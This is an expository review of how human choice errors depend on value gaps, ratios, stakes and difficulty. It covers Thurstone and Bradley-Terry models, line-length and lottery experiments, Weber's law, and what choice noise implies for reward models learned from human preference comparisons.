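# How human choice noise scales with value differences, ratios, stakes and difficulty

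## Choice errors and the models that describe them

Choice noise is the variation in a person's choices that their stable valuation of the options does not explain. People asked twice which of two lines is longer, or which of two gambles they would rather play, sometimes contradict their first answer. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations relate to physical stimuli, measured this inconsistency with weights, lights and sounds. Economists later included it in statistical models of what people buy and how they commute. More recently, AI developers have used the same models to learn from human judgments which of a system's outputs are better, and by how much. The mathematics has changed little across these fields. Researchers still disagree about what the error rate depends on: the absolute difference in value between the options, the ratio of their values, the stakes, or how hard the options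 are to compare.

### When a choice counts as an error

When people choose the longer of two lines, a ruler can show which answer is correct, and the error rate is the share of trials on which they picked the shorter line. Choices between sums of money can be scored the same way if more money is better. Someone who takes $10 when $12 was on offer, with nothing else different, has made a mistake. A psychometric curve plots the share of choices for one option against the difference between the two.

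Tastes have no ruler. If someone picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, and their tastes have not changed, then one of the choices went against their own valuation, but the two choices alone do not reveal which. Such reversals are common. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that their share is substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials. A reversal rate even puts a number on the noise, given some assumptions. If a person picks the better option with probability $p$ each time, independently, they reverse themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$. A reversal rate of 25% then implies $p \approx 0.85$, so an error rate of about 15%. (This takes for granted that the values stayed put, and that the person did not simply remember their first answer.)

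Risky choices fall in between, because everyone can see the amounts in a choice between a sure $10 and a coin flip for $25, but which option is better depends on how the person feels about risk. The exception is dominance, where one option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If two gambles have the same odds, the one with the bigger prize is better for anyone who likes money, so choosing the other is an error.

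Not everyone regards the leftover variation as error. *Decomposable Stochastic Choice* (Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2024) explains that economists often assume the person always picks what is best for them, and that the randomness comes from circumstances hidden from the analyst. For example, choosing a green shirt may look random to an analyst who doesn't know that it is St. Patrick's Day. Other researchers think that choice is random in itself, and would remain so even if the analyst knew everything. When the choices come from many people, disagreement among them also adds to the noise. The same equations cover all these cases, so a good fit is no evidence about where the variation came from.

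### Value plus random error

The basic model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Give option $i$ a value $v_i$. On each occasion the person perceives $v_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random error, and does the same for option $j$. They pick whichever looks larger. So they choose $i$ when $v_i + \varepsilon_i > v_j + \varepsilon_j$, which is to say when $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < v_i - v_j$, and therefore

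$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F(v_i - v_j),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. Economists call this a random utility model. The quantity $v_i - v_j$ is the value gap, and $F$, the curve that turns a value gap into a choice probability, is the link function. To finish the model one has to choose a distribution for the errors.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone assumed that the perceived values of an item follow a normal distribution, and he called their spread the item's "discriminal dispersion". He listed five versions of his law. In the simplest, Case V, every item has the same dispersion and the errors are uncorrelated. The gap between two items, in units of that dispersion, is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the normal deviate of the observed choice share, so a person picks the better of two items one dispersion apart about 76% of the time.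 Thurstone meant the law to hold for handwriting specimens and children's drawings as well as for weights. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied the law to preferences among nationalities, where no instrument could check the values, and described the experiment as a severe test of the law.

The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer right tail. It is less arbitrary than it sounds. The average of many independent signals tends to a normal distribution, while the maximum of many such signals often tends to a Gumbel. Suppose that the perceived value of option $i$ falls below $x$ with probability $F_i(x) = \exp(-w_i e^{-\beta x})$, where $w_i = e^{\beta v_i}$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Multiplying two such functions just adds their weights, $w_i + w_j$, and this makes the integral easy:

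$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \int F_j(x)\,F_i'(x)\,dx = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(v_i - v_j)}}.$$

The curve on the right is the logistic function, and the model is called the logit. For choices between two options, it is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1928 to rate chess players.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the choice between normal and Gumbel errors usually matters very little. The two link functions differ noticeably only in the tails. If both are tuned to give 73% correct at a gap of 2, then at a gap of 6 the logistic curve, which comes from Gumbel errors, gives 95% and the normal gives 97%, a difference few experiments could detect. At a gap of 10 the error rates are 0.67% and 0.10%, a factor of more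 than six, so the choice matters when inferring large gaps from rare errors.

The logit can also be derived from several axioms, which Hamilton and colleagues collect. One is that odds should multiply. If A beats B with odds of $e$ to 1 (73%), and B beats C with the same odds, then A should beat C with odds of $e^2$ to 1 (88%). Any set of pairwise probabilities with this property is a Bradley-Terry model. So is any set in which the number of wins per item carries all the information about the items' strengths. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the model from his 1959 choice axiom, which requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, found a weaker condition that is enough within Thurstone's framework. If someone choosing among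 coffee, tea and milk has the same total probability of choosing coffee when offered several identical cups of each, and the errors are independent and identically distributed, then the errors must be Gumbel. Yellott also proved that choices between pairs cannot establish that the errors are Gumbel, because other error distributions produce exactly the same logistic curve. Only choices from three or more options can rule those distributions out.

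### Precision, lapses and the unit of value

The constant $\beta$ in the logit, called the precision, multiplies the value gap. Higher precision means fewer errors. Its inverse is called the temperature, a name borrowed from physics. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the curve for precisions of 0.2 and 2. At a payoff gap of 5, a person with a precision of 0.2 picks the better option 73% of the time, while a person with a precision of 2 picks it practically always.

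Precision has meaning only relative to a unit of value. Multiplying every value by 100 and dividing $\beta$ by 100 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a precision of 0.5 when values are measured in dollars is the same as 0.005 when they are measured in cents. This is harmless when the values are known amounts of money, but when they are inferred from choices, the choices determine only the product $\beta(v_i - v_j)$, not its two factors. The choices alone therefore cannot show whether one person cares twice as much as another or is half as noisy. Thurstone resolved this by making the dispersion the unit of his scale. Another solution is to fix the values. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that once the utilities are given, the choice probabilities on a single menu of options with unequal utilities determine the precision, since the log odds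 between two options equal the precision times the difference in their utilities.

Some errors have nothing to do with the gap. People look away, or press the wrong key. The lapse rate $\delta$ is the share of choices made at random however large the value gap is, and it changes the model to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\delta}{2} + (1-\delta)\,F\big(\beta(v_i - v_j)\big).$$

*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes lapses as compressing the curve vertically. A lapse rate of 4% caps accuracy at 98%, since half of the random choices are correct by luck. Leaving lapses out of the model can make the estimate of precision much too low. For example, a person with a true precision of 0.5 who lapses on 4% of trials is right 98% of the time at a gap of 20, and fitting a plain logit to that figure gives a precision of 0.19. At a gap of 2, the same mistake gives 0.48, which is nearly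 correct. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on the easiest trials of an experiment don't prove that there are lapses, because those trials may not have been easy enough. Lapses can only be identified from the level at which the curve flattens out.

### Gap, ratio, stakes or difficulty

There are four hypotheses about what drives the error rate, and each changes the model in a different place.

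If errors depend on the absolute gap between values, each option's value carries noise of constant size (additive error), and the logit applies as it stands. If they depend on the ratio, the noise grows in proportion to the value (multiplicative error), as expected from Weber's law, the finding that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus. The simplest version is Luce's ratio rule with an exponent $k$, in which a person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $a^k/(a^k + b^k)$. Under the stakes hypothesis, people take more care when more depends on the choice, so the precision $\beta$ rises. Under the difficulty hypothesis, $\beta$ depends on the particular pair of options. For example, it is easier to compare the areas of two rectangles of equal height than those of a tall thin one and a low wide one, even if the areas differ by the same amount.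 He and Natenzon (2024) measure this difficulty using the distance between two options in the space of their attributes, and apply the measure to a 1969 experiment in which people compared rectangles.

The first two hypotheses are easy to compare in numbers. Take three pairs of amounts, an additive logit with precision 0.5, and a ratio rule with exponent 5. The predicted shares of correct choices are:

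| Pair | Gap | Ratio | Additive logit | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 2 | 1.20 | 73% | 71% |
| 100 and 102 | 2 | 1.02 | 73% | 52% |
| 100 and 120 | 20 | 1.20 | over 99.9% | 71% |

An experimenter who tested only the first pair would learn nothing about which rule is right. Adding 90 to both amounts leads to the second pair, where the ratio rule is close to a coin flip and the logit has not moved. Multiplying both by ten leads to the third, where the logit leaves almost no errors and the ratio rule has not moved. (Note that multiplying all payoffs is also the standard way to raise the stakes. If people do better on the third pair than on the first, this could be the larger gap at constant precision, or greater care, or both.)

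So far this looks like a clean contest. It is less clean than it looks, because the ratio rule *is* a logit. Divide the top and bottom by $a^k$:

$$\frac{a^k}{a^k + b^k} = \frac{1}{1 + (b/a)^k} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln a - \ln b)}}.$$

This is the additive model with precision $k$, applied to the logarithm of value. A person whose errors depend on the ratio of dollar amounts has the same choice probabilities, on every pair, as a person with constant errors and logarithmic utility of money, so we cannot tell them apart however many comparisons we observe.

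The axioms don't decide between the logit and the ratio rule unless the scale is fixed first. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz point out that, on a given scale of value, Luce's axiom only makes the probability of an option proportional to *some* function of its value. An exponential function gives the logit, and a power gives the ratio rule. One way to select the exponential is to require that adding a constant to every payoff leave the choice probabilities unchanged, which the ratio rule violates, as Goeree and colleagues note. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz propose another condition. If two choices have no bearing on each other, such as picking a pasta and picking a detergent, a model should predict the same behavior whether it treats them as two decisions or as one decision among all the combinations, with the values added up. Under mild further assumptions, only the logit meets this condition. With an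 exponent of 5, for example, the ratio rule predicts that a person making two separate choices between 10 and 12 will get both right 51% of the time, but will pick the best of the four combined totals (20, 22, 22 and 24) only 37% of the time. This is an elegant argument for the logit as a modeling standard, but it is weaker as evidence about people, and Sandomirskiy and Tamuz acknowledge that real behavior satisfies the condition only approximately at best.

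Whether choice errors depend on the difference or the ratio between values can be determined only relative to an independently measured scale of value. Lengths and dollars already have such a scale, so the question is empirical. For tastes, the scale has to come from something other than the choices under study, such as ratings or decisions about risk, and the answer is only as reliable as that measurement.

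Difficulty is different because no rescaling of values can account for it. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, a logit on any scale predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. But suppose A and C are very easy to compare, and A wins 97% of the time. No assignment of values to the three options can reproduce all three rates with a single precision.

### Why reward learning depends on errors

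Reward learning normally starts with no independent scale. Developers show people pairs of AI outputs, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model that scores each output. The AI is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. The usual fit is Bradley-Terry with the precision set to 1, so the gap between two scores is the log odds of the choice. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, 2.2 to 90%, and 4.6 to 99%. *ResponseRank* (2025) observes that a single label mainly shows which output is preferred, and that the strength of the preference enters through the choice probabilities.

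A labeler who never errs picks the better output every time, whether it is slightly or much better, so the labels don't show the size of the difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information about reward, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise (another name for the logit model's noise) also reveal cardinal information. The fitting procedure also breaks down without errors. If one group of items never loses to the rest, the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite, so Hamilton and colleagues have to assume that every group of items has lost at least once to something outside it.

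This holds for comparisons between definite outcomes, but choices between lotteries can reveal the size of a preference without any noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a prize of unknown value, with equal probability. We can't infer how large the prize is just from knowing that someone ranks it above 0 and 0 above the loss. If they maximize expected reward and take the risky action, the prize must be worth at least 10. Ordinary comparison data contain two finished outputs and no lottery, so the error rate is the only source of information about the size of a preference.

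Inferring the size of a value difference from choice frequency depends heavily on the noise model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that how often an option is chosen does not measure how important the difference is. A fixed typo and a corrected drug dose might each win nine comparisons out of ten, and Bradley-Terry would give both the same gap of 2.2. The paper adds that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair of responses, so they don't show how often one response would be chosen over the other.

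*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities if the precision can differ from pair to pair, depending on how much attention the labeler pays, and each pair can have a default, a pull toward one answer regardless of reward. More data of the same kind does not help. Without defaults, the choices reveal the order of the values but not the sizes of the differences between them, as with the labeler who never errs. If the log odds on a pair are $\ell_{ij}$, a precision of $\ell_{ij}/(v_i - v_j)$ reproduces them for every set of values that ranks each pair the way the majority of choices did.

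## Absolute gaps: do errors fall smoothly as one option gets better?

The standard models assume that errors become rarer as the value gap grows. Fitting one of these models to choices cannot test this assumption, because fitting sets the values to make the choices match the assumed curve as closely as possible. Testing it requires values from a source other than those choices.

In an early study published in 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets on poker dice to measure expected utility (the average utility of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). They plotted how often a person took a bet against the difference in expected utility between taking and refusing it. Some plots showed an S-shaped curve that passed through 50% where the difference was zero. But they had constructed the utilities from the bets to which each person seemed indifferent, and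 interpolated the rest, so a bet that someone took half the time had a utility difference of zero by definition. Mosteller and Nogee admitted that this part of the result was "built into the expected utilities by the construction", and that they had selected which people's plots to show. The rise on either side of the midpoint was not built in, but a few selected plots are weak evidence for it.

### Estimating values on half of the choices

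Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) avoided the circularity by estimating each person's utilities from half of their choices and testing the prediction on the other half. They analyzed 93 students, who each decided on 170 card bets. In each round, the students saw one red card, two black cards and a prize, and could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would be higher than the red one. The red and black decks each ran from 1 to 10. If the red card was an 8 and the black cards were a 2 and a 4, two of the eight remaining black cards would win (the 9 and the 10), so the chance of winning was 1 in 4 and the fair prize was 40 cents. The prizes offered ranged from 50% below the fair prize to 50% above it.

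The researchers could use the cards to compare three possible causes of error. The first was the gap in expected utility between betting and passing, which depends on the person's attitude to risk. The second was the gap in expected value, or average money. The third was how close the numbers on the cards were, since people are slower and less accurate at telling 6 from 5 than 9 from 2. That closeness doesn't affect the odds in this game. With a red 8 on the table, for example, black cards of 6 and 7 leave the same chance of winning as a 2 and a 4.

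To show why they split the data, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani simulated 93 people who chose between bets at random. When they fitted a utility function to all of each simulated person's choices and plotted those same choices against the fitted utility gaps, they got a regular S-shaped curve. The curve disappeared when they fitted the function to half of the choices and plotted the other half.

A smaller example shows where such a curve comes from. Suppose someone decides on 20 bets by flipping a coin, and two candidate utility functions recommend opposite actions on every bet. If we keep the function that agrees with more of the choices, it will agree with 59% of them on average, even though neither function has anything to do with how the person chose. On 20 new bets, it will agree with 50% on average. A real fit involves many more than two candidates, so there are more chances to find a pattern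 that isn't there.

The real students passed the test that the simulated ones failed. Their error rates were close to 50% when the utility gap was near zero, fell gradually as it widened, and came close to zero at the largest gaps. On average, 27% of a student's choices went against their estimated utility, and individual rates ranged from 10% to 44%. Measured against expected value, the average was 36%, and the share of bets taken rose only unevenly with the gap. A 1% larger utility gap raised the probability of a correct choice by 0.183%, compared with 0.120% for expected value. These two figures define "correct" differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but decision times support the same conclusion, since they shortened as the utility gap grew and showed no such pattern for expected value. Once the model included the utility gap, the closeness of the card numbers had no significant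 effect on errors, though people may still misperceive the prizes or the odds themselves.

The results held under other utility functions and another noise model. The 27% probably overestimates noise, because a wrong estimate of someone's risk attitude makes some of their correct choices look like errors. The experiment also did not compare utility differences with utility ratios as explanations, so it shows that errors decline gradually but does not show that the absolute gap drives the decline.

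### Choosing the longer line for money

Lengths need no estimating. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, had 119 people choose between two lines on a screen and paid them more for choosing a longer one. Participants could view only one line at a time, but they could click back and forth for as long as they liked. Each person judged 60 pairs twice, which makes 14,280 choices. The lines were between 120 and 320 pixels long (about 6 to 15 cm) and differed by 1 to 40 pixels. (Duffy and Smith write of 12 distinct differences, but the pairs they list contain 16.)

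For pairs in which the longer line measured 160, 240 or 320 pixels, people chose it this often:

| Difference (pixels) | Longer line 160 | Longer line 240 | Longer line 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 15 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
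| 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

Down each column, accuracy rises smoothly from about 50% to nearly 100%. Accuracy also fell with difficulty in an earlier experiment that offered two to six lines and grouped trials into three broad levels. Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, report that people in that experiment found the longest line in 96% of easy trials, 75% of medium ones and 39% of difficult ones.

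The rows suggest that errors depend on more than the absolute gap. At a difference of 20 pixels, the error rate is 1.7% when the longer line measures 160 pixels and 9.2% when it measures 320. Over all pairs, every additional 100 pixels in the longer line lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, as much as shrinking the difference by 2.6 pixels. Accuracy was almost the same for pairs with the same ratio. People were right 89.5% of the time on 160 against 150 and 90.8% on 320 against 300. They were right 95.8% of the time on both 160 against 145 and 320 against 290. Duffy and Smith also fitted models with constant noise to the lengths and to their logarithms, and the models using logarithms fitted better throughout. This is what one would expect if errors depended on the ratio, because the ratio rule is a logit on logarithms. So errors fall smoothly as the absolute gap grows, but the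 size of the fall depends on how long the lines are.

Payment could in principle explain some of this, because longer lines were also worth more. To check, Duffy and Smith used two pay rates. Pay rose from nothing for a 120-pixel line to $20 for a 320-pixel line in one treatment, and to $10 in the other. Choosing a line 10 pixels too short therefore cost $1 or 50 cents if the trial was one of the two drawn for payment.

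Doubling the pay doubled every value gap in dollars and made no detectable difference to accuracy. If the noise were a constant number of dollars, a pair with 79% accuracy overall should have split into about 72% at the low rate and 87% at the high rate. In fact, accuracy over all pairs was 0.3 points lower at the high rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to +1.0. People did put in slightly more effort for the higher pay, clicking between the lines more often. The errors evidently arose in perceiving lengths, and the money attached to those lengths was the wrong scale on which to measure the gap. (The stakes were low even in the better-paid treatment. With a 1 in 60 chance that a trial counted, a 10-pixel error cost less than two cents on average.)

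The line experiment also tests whether the choices fit on one scale. If people choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, a model with one value per line and one common precision predicts that they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. The 60 pairs contain 56 such triples, and 54 of them met this condition. In 100 simulated repetitions of the experiment, using a model that satisfies the condition exactly, the median number of triples that met it was also 54, so the two exceptions are no more than expected by chance.

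### The tail of the curve

Duffy and Smith concluded that Gumbel errors, which produce the logistic curve, describe their data better than normal errors. They compared the two in 18 versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Gumbel errors had the lower, and therefore better, score in 17 of them. When Duffy and Smith simulated data with known errors, the criterion identified the right distribution at least 92% of the time.

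That result is less convincing than it looks because the simulated people were all identical. Real people differ in precision, and a mixture of people with normal errors has fatter tails than a normal curve. If half of people compare two lines with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and the other half with 15, together they are right 86% of the time at a difference of 10 pixels and wrong 1.1% of the time at 30. A single normal curve with the same accuracy at 10 pixels predicts 0.05% errors at 30, and a logistic curve predicts 0.4%. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike would therefore reject normal errors, even though each person's errors were normal.

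The data give some support to this explanation. When the model gave everyone the same precision and no side bias, the logit led by 52 points (14,169 against 14,221). When each person had their own precision and their own bias toward the left or right line, the lead shrank to 6 points, and when the model used logarithms of length, the normal curve led by 1 point. The evidence for Gumbel errors within a person is therefore weak. Letting side bias vary between people improved the criterion by more than 1,000 points, while choosing between logit and normal never changed it by more than 69.

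The errors at large gaps also don't show whether the logistic or the normal curve is right. Extrapolated from the 79.4% accuracy at 240 against 230 pixels, the logistic curve predicts an error rate of 0.45% at 240 against 200, a gap four times as large. That is about one error in the 238 choices people made on that pair. The normal curve predicts 0.05%, or one error in every eight experiments of this size. People made one error, which fits the logistic curve, but a normal curve with a lapse rate of 0.8% predicts just as many, since half of all lapses lead to a wrong choice.

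Lapses seem to have been rare in this experiment. On the three pairs with the largest ratios (160 against 120, 160 against 130 and 240 against 200), people made 2 errors in 714 choices, which a lapse rate of about 0.6% would explain. But even rare lapses can greatly change the inferred gaps. One error in 238 choices corresponds to a logit gap of 5.5 and two errors to 4.8, so one accidental error lowers the estimate by 0.7, which is the difference between a coin flip and a two-to-one preference. Large gaps estimated from choice shares are therefore much less trustworthy than small ones, whichever curve is right.

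### Mistakes or deliberate randomization

Someone who switches between two options they like about equally may be mixing on purpose rather than making a mistake. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva argued this in 2017, after an experiment in which 80 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. About 29% of them paid at least once to have a coin decide. Even when warned that the same question would come three times in a row, 71% changed their answer at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that differences in expected utility did little to predict who switched when, which would be a problem for any model in which errors depend on the gap.

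*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) traces that last finding to the lotteries used. The "easy" pairs differed by $15 to $60 in expected value and the "hard" ones by at most $7.25, with nothing in between. The regression included labels for hard and easy, which accounted for nearly all the variation in the gap.

In a new experiment, 103 people chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times. Most of the pairs were chosen to fill the gap between hard and easy ones, and utilities were estimated from 20 separate pairs. People were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new intermediate pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. Later, the same people could choose a mixture of the two lotteries by picking an urn with zero to four balls for one lottery and the rest for the other. They chose to mix in 25% of cases, mostly on the pairs on which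 people had been inconsistent.

If the earlier inconsistency had been an attempt to produce the preferred mixture, the two should match. Someone who wanted three balls out of four for a lottery should have picked that lottery three times out of four. The two matched in only 15% of the 945 cases in which people chose to mix. Someone who chose at random each time, with odds set by their preferred mixture, would often miss an exact match by luck, but would still get one about 41% of the time given the mixtures people asked for. The stronger evidence is that in 61% of these cases the person had given the same answer all four times, while choosing at random in this way would produce that in about 25%.

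People sometimes want to randomize their choices, but not often. In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 221 people a coin flip at various prices. People took it 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 never paid for one. When no coin was on offer, they were inconsistent on 32% of the repeated pairs. Asked afterwards, most of those who had noticed the repetitions said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they hadn't tried, 10 described something like hedging. Deliberate mixing accounts for some inconsistency near indifference, but most of it looks like noise.

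One lottery pair, in which one option dominated the other but had only slightly higher expected utility, did not follow the pattern. Only 4 of the 103 participants in the first experiment chose inconsistently on it, compared with about half on hard pairs with similar gaps. A model that adds errors of constant size to each lottery's utility cannot produce both results, but one in which a person's risk attitude varies randomly can, because no risk attitude makes a dominated lottery better.

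### Noise in choices and in stated values

Researchers can ask someone to choose between a lottery and a sure $30, or ask what sure amount would be as good as the lottery. The second method gives a value in dollars directly, but its answers are noisy too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 68,448 linked pairs of answers from earlier experiments in which the same people had both chosen and stated a value.

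In O'Donoghue and colleagues' model, each person has a true indifference point. A stated value is that point plus a random error. In a choice, the person takes the sure amount if it exceeds the point plus a different random error. The spread of stated values can be observed directly, but the spread behind the choices must be inferred from how quickly the share choosing the sure amount rises as that amount increases. A slower rise implies a wider spread. Assuming normal distributions, they estimated a median standard deviation of about $24 for choices and $14 for stated values.

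Both figures mix noise with real differences between people. If each person has the same indifference point in both tasks, the real differences are what the two sets of answers share, with an estimated standard deviation of roughly $10. Subtracting the variance of these differences from each total leaves noise with a standard deviation of about $22 in choices and just under $10 in stated values, by a rough calculation from medians. A person who is truly indifferent at $20 would then choose a sure $30 over the lottery only 68% of the time, but state a value below $30 for the lottery 85% of the time. Unequal noise is enough to produce such mismatches, which researchers have often taken as proof that people have no stable preferences or that one of the methods is biased.

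How much noisier choices are than stated values depends on the question. For a sure amount against a two-outcome lottery, the median spreads were $17 for choices and $14 for stated values. With a three-outcome lottery, the spreads were $48 and $15.

The comparison depends on preferences being the same in both tasks, and the same estimates cast doubt on that. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether the average indifference point was equal for choices and stated values in 84 groups of questions, and rejected equality in 77% or 82% of them, depending on the method. The differences had no consistent direction overall. People tended to be more risk-averse when choosing if the lotteries had two outcomes, but more risk-averse when stating a value if the lotteries had three. If people weigh a lottery differently in the two tasks, part of the extra spread in choices may be real variation in preferences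 rather than noise.

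## Ratios: Weber's law and the noisy perception of numbers

In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, pairs with the same ratio of lengths were about equally hard to tell apart. The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found a similar pattern for lifted weights in the 1830s. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of about 4 grams at 200 grams, and about 20 grams at a kilogram. Weber's law is $\Delta x = kx$, where $x$ is the size of the stimulus, $\Delta x$ is the smallest difference that people reliably notice, and $k$ is a constant for each sense (about 0.02 for lifted weights).

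Gustav Fechner turned the law into a scale of sensation in 1860. If each noticeable step adds 2%, a weight of 100 grams goes up to 102, then 104.04, and so on. After $n$ steps the weight is $100 \times 1.02^n$, so it takes 35 steps to reach 200 grams and another 35 to reach 400. Fechner assumed that every step adds the same amount of sensation, which would make sensation grow with the logarithm of the weight.

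The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because Weber's law describes how often people confuse two weights, not how heavy either one feels. If felt heaviness and its random error were both proportional to weight, the pattern of confusions would be nearly the same. When the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people in the 1950s to assign numbers directly to their sensations, their answers followed power curves, not logarithms.

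Weber's law fails for very weak stimuli, because the senses have some noise of their own that doesn't shrink with the stimulus. A common correction is $\Delta x = k(x + a)$. With $k = 0.02$ and $a$ set to 10 grams, the noticeable difference is 2% at a kilogram but 4% at 10 grams. Loudness also departs from the law. For pure tones, the noticeable change falls from about a third of the intensity at 20 decibels above the threshold of hearing to about an eighth at 80 decibels. This departure is fairly small for a millionfold rise in intensity, and psychologists call it the "near miss" to Weber's law.

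### Do people perceive sums of money this way?

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that they often do. The idea comes from experiments in which people see two clouds of dots, too many to count quickly, and say which has more. Suppose that $n$ dots leave an impression equal to $\ln n$ plus a normal error whose standard deviation $\nu$ is the same for every $n$. People who go by the larger impression then pick the second cloud with probability

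$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\nu$ is 0.15, which is roughly right for dots, people can tell 12 from 10 about 80% of the time, and 120 from 100 just as often.

Khaw and colleagues point to evidence that people form a rough sense of how large a written number is, even when they can read it exactly. The time it takes to say which of two numerals is larger depends on how far apart they are on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale. When Stanislas Dehaene and J. Frederico Marques asked people to estimate the prices of products, the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the price. Weber's law doesn't explain mistakes about the digits themselves. For example, someone who mishears "$34.13" is more likely to think of $44.13 than of $34.89.

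People don't have to rely on this rough sense. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to take $20 when $22 is on offer, because anyone who can count knows which is more. Their theory is about choices in which the numbers have to be weighed against each other, and even there a careful person could do the arithmetic instead. (Number perception made no clear difference in Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's card bets, for example.)

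### From noisy numbers to a choice probability

In the model, a person chooses between a sure amount $C$ and a gamble that pays $X$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The person knows $p$ exactly, but their impressions of the two amounts, $r_X$ and $r_C$, are the logarithms of $X$ and $C$ plus independent normal errors with standard deviation $\nu$.

The chooser doesn't take the impressions at face value. They have some idea of what amounts to expect, and an impression of a very large amount is more likely than not to be an overestimate. In the model, they expect the logarithm of each amount to follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, their best guess of $\ln X$ is then a weighted average of the impression and $\mu$, with a weight on the impression of

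$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}.$$

The amount they expect to win, given the impression, is $e^{\alpha + \beta r_X}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The same formula with $r_C$ gives their estimate of the sure amount. Someone who only wants as much money as possible on average should take the gamble when

$$p\,e^{\alpha + \beta r_X} > e^{\alpha + \beta r_C}.$$

The $\alpha$ cancels. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ turns this into $r_X - r_C > \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{p}$. The difference between the impressions is normal, with mean $\ln(X/C)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$, so

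$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(X/C) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{p}}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right).$$

The probability of taking the gamble depends on $X$ and $C$ only through their ratio, so doubling both amounts does not change that probability. This property is called scale invariance.

### Testing scale invariance

Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount of money and a 58% chance of winning a prize. The sure amount had six values, from $5.55 to $31.40, each about 1.41 times the one before. The prize was between one and four times the sure amount. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would judge the offers instead of calculating. Each offer came up several times, in random order.

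When plotted against the ratio of prize to sure amount, the curves for the six sure amounts nearly coincided. If people valued money in dollars and their noise were a constant number of dollars, they should have become much more consistent when both amounts were multiplied by four, say from $5.55 and $11.10 to $22.20 and $44.40. The curve for $31.40 was an exception. It was somewhat flatter, because people turned down large prizes more often than the model predicts, and it is also less certain, because fewer participants saw that amount. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people may not have expected prizes above $50 and so underestimated them.

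They also compared a single two-parameter curve for all the choices with separate curves for each sure amount, which take twelve parameters in total. With everyone's data pooled, the separate curves predicted choices held back from the fitting very slightly better (log likelihood −938.1 against −940.0), but not by enough to justify ten more parameters. The evidence favored the single curve by a factor of more than 400,000.

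When they fitted each participant separately, the factor rose to more than $10^{674}$. It is so large because the separate curves, with twelve parameters per person, overfitted badly and predicted the held-back choices worse than coin flips would have (a log likelihood of −2,215, against roughly −1,500 for coin flips). It would therefore be wrong to read the factor as near-certainty about scale invariance, for which the nearly coinciding curves are better evidence.

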